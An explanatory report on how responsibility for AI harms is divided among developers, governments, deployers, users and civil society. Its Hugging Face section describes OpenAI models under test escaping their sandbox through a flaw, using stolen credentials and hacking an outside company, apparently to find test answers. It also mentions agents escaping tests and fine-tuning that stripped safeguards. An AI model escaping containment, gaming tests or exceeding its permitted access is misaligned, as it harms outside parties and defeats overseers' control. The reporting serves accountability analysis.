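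Companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low scores for responsibility. This is a little surprising, because a company that rents out thousands of chips could refuse to rent them for a dangerous project. The study grouped suppliers of data and computing power together, though, and the experts' comments suggest that the two have different responsibilities.

It is normal for the people most at risk to differ from those who must prevent the harm. Saeri and colleagues give the example of aviation, where passengers are exposed to crashes but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent them. Aviation also has binding standards, enforcement and liability, which give those responsible a reason to protect passengers, while AI has few equivalents so far.

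The ratings can't show who should do what, because each one combines obligation, capability and causal influence into a single number. A regulator with a duty to act but no technical staff could get the same score as a developer with excellent staff and no duty to act.

Developers and governments can both be rated highly responsible and still wait for each other to act, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". They also warn that the two groups could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

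The study also did not ask which measures would work. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations carried on as usual, and about a 12% chance if they made "pragmatic" efforts. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to care about it. The main disagreement, over whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers build, is partly about values, so a better sample would not settle it.

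### What Americans say

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans online in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each participant considered what might go wrong with an imaginary chatbot. In one scenario, it gives a cook a recipe containing nuts for a guest who is allergic to them. The researchers then asked, as an open question, who should address the potential harms of such systems. Regulators and government came up in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%, but end users in only 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. Participants could name several parties, and 29.5% said the work should be a joint effort.

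An earlier survey had a rather different result. For *Who is responsible?* (2024), David and colleagues asked 525 American adults about the responsibility of individuals, technology corporations and governments for governing AI. According to Li and colleagues' summary, respondents generally assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

The form of the question may explain much of the difference. People answering an open question write down whoever comes to mind, whereas David and colleagues chose their three parties in advance. Suppose 100 people all believe users should check a chatbot's answers, but only 12 think to mention it. The result for users would be 12% on an open question, but all 100 people would assign individual users some responsibility if a question listed them and asked how responsible they are.

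The words also had different meanings. "Individuals" can include voters, parents and employees, and governing AI can mean voting or campaigning as much as checking a recipe. Li and colleagues counted end users separately from the general public. Their participants had also just been thinking about a product going wrong, which probably drew their attention to its maker (one wrote, "They built it").

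The samples are another possible reason. In the later survey, 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. People who use chatbots every week have seen them make more mistakes, and may be less willing to take the blame for those mistakes. No participant in either survey answered both kinds of question, so it is impossible to say how much each explanation contributes.

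People can also hold a party responsible without trusting it. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems. Respondents considered every one important for technology companies and governments to manage, but had only low to moderate trust in these institutions to manage AI. This fits the later answers, in which many people wanted government to make sure AI companies did their part.

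The participants who mentioned users mostly wanted them to check answers and not rely on AI too much. That is reasonable if users know what to look for, but the people in Li and colleagues' survey seldom mentioned problems that begin with a developer's choices, such as how to collect data, and one thought that AI was "non biased and fact based". Li and colleagues therefore warn against giving users responsibility without power, and want companies to build in features that help users check answers.

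### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A company that builds a model or system is a provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer. Someone who uses AI only in private life is not a deployer and has no such duties.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, publish a summary of its training data |
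| Provider of one of the most capable models | Also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants | Manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, write instructions |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as an employer that uses this software | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, stop using it and report if it appears dangerous |

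The duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, most of them until December 2027.

A company can change roles under the Act by changing what a product is used for. Suppose a bank uses a general chatbot to decide which customers get loans. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the bank the information it needs to meet those duties, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

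Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that adapts a frontier model to its own records would use far less. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

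### Publishing a plan and reducing a risk

The EU requires companies to "assess and mitigate" serious risks, although a code of practice that the Commission endorsed lets each company set out and justify the level of risk it will accept. American states have mainly required companies to publish and report information.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027 of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 large frontier developers there will also need a yearly independent audit. (This is not the Illinois bill supported by OpenAI, which would limit developers' liability.)

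Legislators in both California and New York had wanted stricter laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The next year he signed SB 53, which its sponsor had softened to overcome the industry's objections, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

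The American car law of 1966 led to specific requirements, such as seat belts. If Congress had followed the approach of SB 53, carmakers would have written and published their own crash policies.

Publishing a safety framework still makes a developer's voluntary promises partly enforceable, because under SB 53 California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The developer can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The risk of a fine gives companies a motive to promise little, though Illinois's auditors may at least find out whether they keep the promises they make.

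### Who pays when AI causes harm

Liability can encourage safety without a regulator having to specify each precaution. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make liability claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

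The EU's revised general rules on product liability are due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and so can a company that substantially modifies the product.

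These rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. They do not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. If a faulty system wrongly refused a woman a loan, she would have to rely on other laws. The withdrawn directive might have helped her prove her case. Companies cannot claim under the new rules.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had suggested something similar after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, claiming that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

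Defendants in California cannot use "the AI did it" as a defence, but they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame. Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may work nearly as well as blaming the AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. A user sets an AI agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and may change them as it goes along.

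### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI blamed the user, 16-year-old Adam Raine, in a lawsuit that his parents filed against the company and Sam Altman in August 2025. Raine, a Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

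OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, arguing that his death resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

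His history is relevant to what caused his death, and a court may find that ChatGPT made no difference. The argument about misuse is weaker. Manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, as carmakers do for drivers' mistakes, and OpenAI showed that it had foreseen this misuse when it banned using ChatGPT for self-harm. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A distressed teenager could hardly have known that, and if the complaint is right about the flagged messages, OpenAI had the means to notice what was happening.

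OpenAI can fairly reply that no company can prevent every misuse, and that a knife-maker isn't liable for every stabbing. But a knife-maker can't tell when a customer is in danger. A jury can also find both sides at fault and reduce the damages. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI was blaming a person.

The suit brought some changes before any verdict. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that month he was "encouraged" by the company's actions and by a talk with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The controls help families whose parents know about them and, like earlier controls on phones, leave parents part of the work of protecting their children.

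Florida went further on 1 June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman personally. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and it wants up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Suing the chief executive is one answer to the problem of many hands, but Florida will have to show what Altman himself knew or did.

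### The Hugging Face break-in

Adam Raine had chosen to use ChatGPT, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed a company that had no part in the test they were undergoing. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

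They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. They used stolen credentials and other methods to get in, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

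SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to KQED. The law mainly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI would have reported even a covered incident to a state office, not to the public. New York's shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if the law's definition excludes an incident. Gaps in incident reporting are common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

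State officials therefore had to ask OpenAI for an explanation, and 15 states demanded one on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. His complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

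*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. Some evidence supports this. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, told KQED that people there had worked on what might happen when models became able to break through infrastructure to reach their goals. Anthropic had also seen a model escape from an isolated system in April, after a researcher challenged it to do so. OpenAI could answer that it did not know about the particular flaw its models used, but a company that tests models' ability to hack should expect them to look for flaws nobody has found.

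Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

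OpenAI has a point. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but their rivals may have had them too. If only the companies that disclose failures get sued, others will keep quiet. The best solution is to require every developer to report containment failures. The gap between 27 and 80 also suggests that voluntary disclosure was not working well even at one of the more open companies.

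The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A judge could instead count, for example, the number of people misled, and reach a much larger total. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to stop the practices. The order could matter most, because it would legally require one company to reduce risk, which SB 53 does not do.

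Public nuisance suits have had mixed results. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million after cities and counties in California sued them over lead paint. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a similar case about opioids, holding that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. California's claim is unusual because it largely concerns what OpenAI does inside its laboratories, before it has a product to sell.

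European officials may face the same difficulty. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. Both the European and the Californian exemptions make sense only if tests do not affect outside systems.

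### Faults that deployers and users cannot see

In the Hugging Face break-in, one company had built the agents and was running the test, but most AI products involve several companies. Reed and colleagues explain that a model's developer knows its limits and the failures found so far, but not how customers will use it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically able. The final user understands the purpose best but may know nothing about failures that others found earlier.

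Commercial secrecy is one reason that knowledge doesn't reach users. A supplier may also be unaware of a fault, or the fault may appear only when several companies' work is combined. Suppose a lender buys an AI agent that can let borrowers skip a payment. A software firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model and instructed it to keep customers happy. The developer had found in tests that the model tends to give in to repeated requests, but recorded this only in an internal report. Each choice is fairly harmless alone, but together they create an agent that lets any borrower who keeps asking skip a payment. When the financial regulator asks why, the lender must answer, because it holds the licence.

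The EU AI Act would help only partly. The developer would have to tell the software firm about the model's abilities and limits. But if the agent is not a high-risk system, the Act gives the software firm no general duty to pass this on to the lender. The lender could demand the information in its contract, but a small lender has little bargaining power. Developers' standard terms also often limit what they will pay if something goes wrong.

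Reed and colleagues think the regulated company should remain primarily responsible, but regulators should also hold its suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would probably add to the duties of companies like Microsoft. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, also wants responsibilities to follow each party's actual control. Dividing responsibility this finely lets every firm argue for a smaller share while the injured person waits for compensation. The EU's product liability rules avoid this by letting a victim claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then divide the cost among themselves.

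Users and deployers should still be responsible for what they can reasonably check. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked up the cases in a few minutes. The lender could have tested its agent with persistent borrowers just as easily, but only if someone had told it that persistence was the problem.

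## What falls to civil society: outside testers, whistleblowers and campaigners

When neither companies nor governments deal with the AI faults that deployers and users can't see, people in civil society often try to. Outside testers check companies' claims, whistleblowers disclose what insiders know, and campaigners press for rules. Whistleblowers start as insiders, but they act for the public, usually against their employer's wishes.

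| Task | Access it needs | Money it needs | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Unreleased models, internal data, staff to interview | Salaries for experts whom AI companies would also like to hire | A right to enter and to publish, which at present comes only from an agreement with the company |
| Disclosing what insiders know | None beyond what the employee already has | A lawyer, and savings to live on after losing a job | Protection from dismissal and lawsuits |
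| Pressing for rules | Legislators, voters and evidence to show them | Lobbyists and, in elections, advertising | Freedom to speak and spend; only legislators can pass the rules |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This speed-up was Amodei's first reason for wanting a slowdown, and it bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models.

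METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

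Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

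METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, on the simplest reading AI added 0.8, and hiring and everything else added 0.2. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the chips to run it.

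Outsiders could not have done this from public information. Mowshowitz points out that, judging only by released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores made a lasting change in the rate seem more likely.

### What METR found wrong with the risk reports

Anthropic acknowledged in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

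The public sentence was defensible, but a doubling was one way to meet the threshold, so readers needed to know how close the company was. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the August review. After reading the new assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The argument relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company assessing its own work could easily have missed the difference between a true conclusion and a well-supported one.

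### When the company controls the evidence

Readers cannot check most of the November findings in the same way. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

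Anthropic's reason is respectable. A detailed account of how one lab doubled its pace would help others do the same, which most of METR's readers want to avoid. But the reason applies to almost any good evidence about acceleration, and Anthropic also has trade secrets to protect and had shares to sell that month.

METR could at least say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its terms had been weaker in the spring, when it assessed the risk of AI agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn after a bad result. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out an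 unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions.

A tester in this position still has some choices. It can insist before it starts that it will name any company that withdraws. It can compare what a company writes in private with what it tells the public, as METR did with the factor of two. It can also ask the company to publish the redacted evidence after a year or so, when rivals would gain little from it. If the company refuses, the tester can decline to publish a reassuring conclusion that nobody can check.

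None of this compels a company to hand over documents. Congress can, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read the evidence without giving it to rivals.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team now had access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in its offices, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

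A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had answered "No." METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. It also shares a building with some lab employees, and the free tokens it receives are worth a lot of money. It received $10 million through a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that the grant was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

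Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR may well meet that standard, but an accountant with the same friendships would probably have to turn down the audit. But METR's reviews of the February and August reports are not what one would expect from a captured evaluator. Gyges's argument about power is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The company has also engaged two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which makes it less dependent on one group's judgement, though it still chooses its evaluators.

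### The right to warn

Employees already have access to the evidence. Frances Haugen showed at Facebook how much one employee could reveal, but AI companies had ways to discourage such disclosures. In May 2024 Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would not take anyone's shares.

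On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

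They asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. The warning included a remedy and was clearly meant for the companies, but the companies had no obligation to agree.

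The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. The whistleblowers were using existing federal protections, but those concern securities law and would not help an employee whose only complaint was that a model was dangerous.

California's SB 53 filled part of the gap in January 2026. It bars large developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

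SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's older law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, the last resort that the 2024 letter argued for most strongly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before making his warning in September, which reached far more people than any official report would have.

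Nobody can yet say how well the California protections work. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027, and few cases will become public because employees can report anonymously. At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers even where no law had been broken, and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January.

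### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Campaigners can work from public evidence, so money matters more to them than access, and they have far less of it than the companies they criticise. Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, had three full-time staff in 2025 when OpenAI subpoenaed it for documents, including its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. A group has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide.

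American charities may not support candidates, but political committees known as super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules over stricter state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, led Public First, an opposing campaign for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million.

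The safety side did better in November, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. But it thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties talked about jobs, chatbots and data centres' electricity use, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI.

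A group's record of wins is therefore poor evidence of its influence. If it backs 20 candidates and 18 of them would have won anyway, it can advertise 18 victories without having changed any of those results. The money may have had more effect on the politicians who watched it being spent. A legislator who knows that one side can fund a challenger may drop a bill, and one who sees that side lose may be bolder next year. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, which would give outsiders a way to present their evidence to Congress.

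Without Anthropic's donation to Public First, the industry's opponents would have been even more heavily outspent, and the donation does not make the group insincere. But a group that depends on one developer may find it hard to demand a rule that the developer opposes, such as the general pause that Amodei calls undesirable. The contest that some voters saw as the public against the AI industry was partly a fight among AI companies and investors.

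### Does outside help let others off?

Gyges thinks presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. The volunteer's dilemma somewhat supports this worry, because once one party does a job, the others have less reason to do it. If METR inspects companies without charging them, Congress may feel less need to pay for inspectors, and a company can answer its critics by pointing to METR's evaluators.

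So far there is little sign that officials would have acted if outsiders had not. The federal government had no inspectors at Anthropic when METR arrived, so METR did not replace any. Outsiders have also helped governments to act. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, and some of the 2024 letter's requests to companies are now law in California.

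The danger is greater when an outside check has no consequences. If METR found that the risk at Anthropic was high, it could publish that conclusion, but no rule would require the company to stop. The citizens who reviewed Harvard's genetic research in 1976 had less expertise than METR and no more power of their own, but the Cambridge council turned their recommendations into law.
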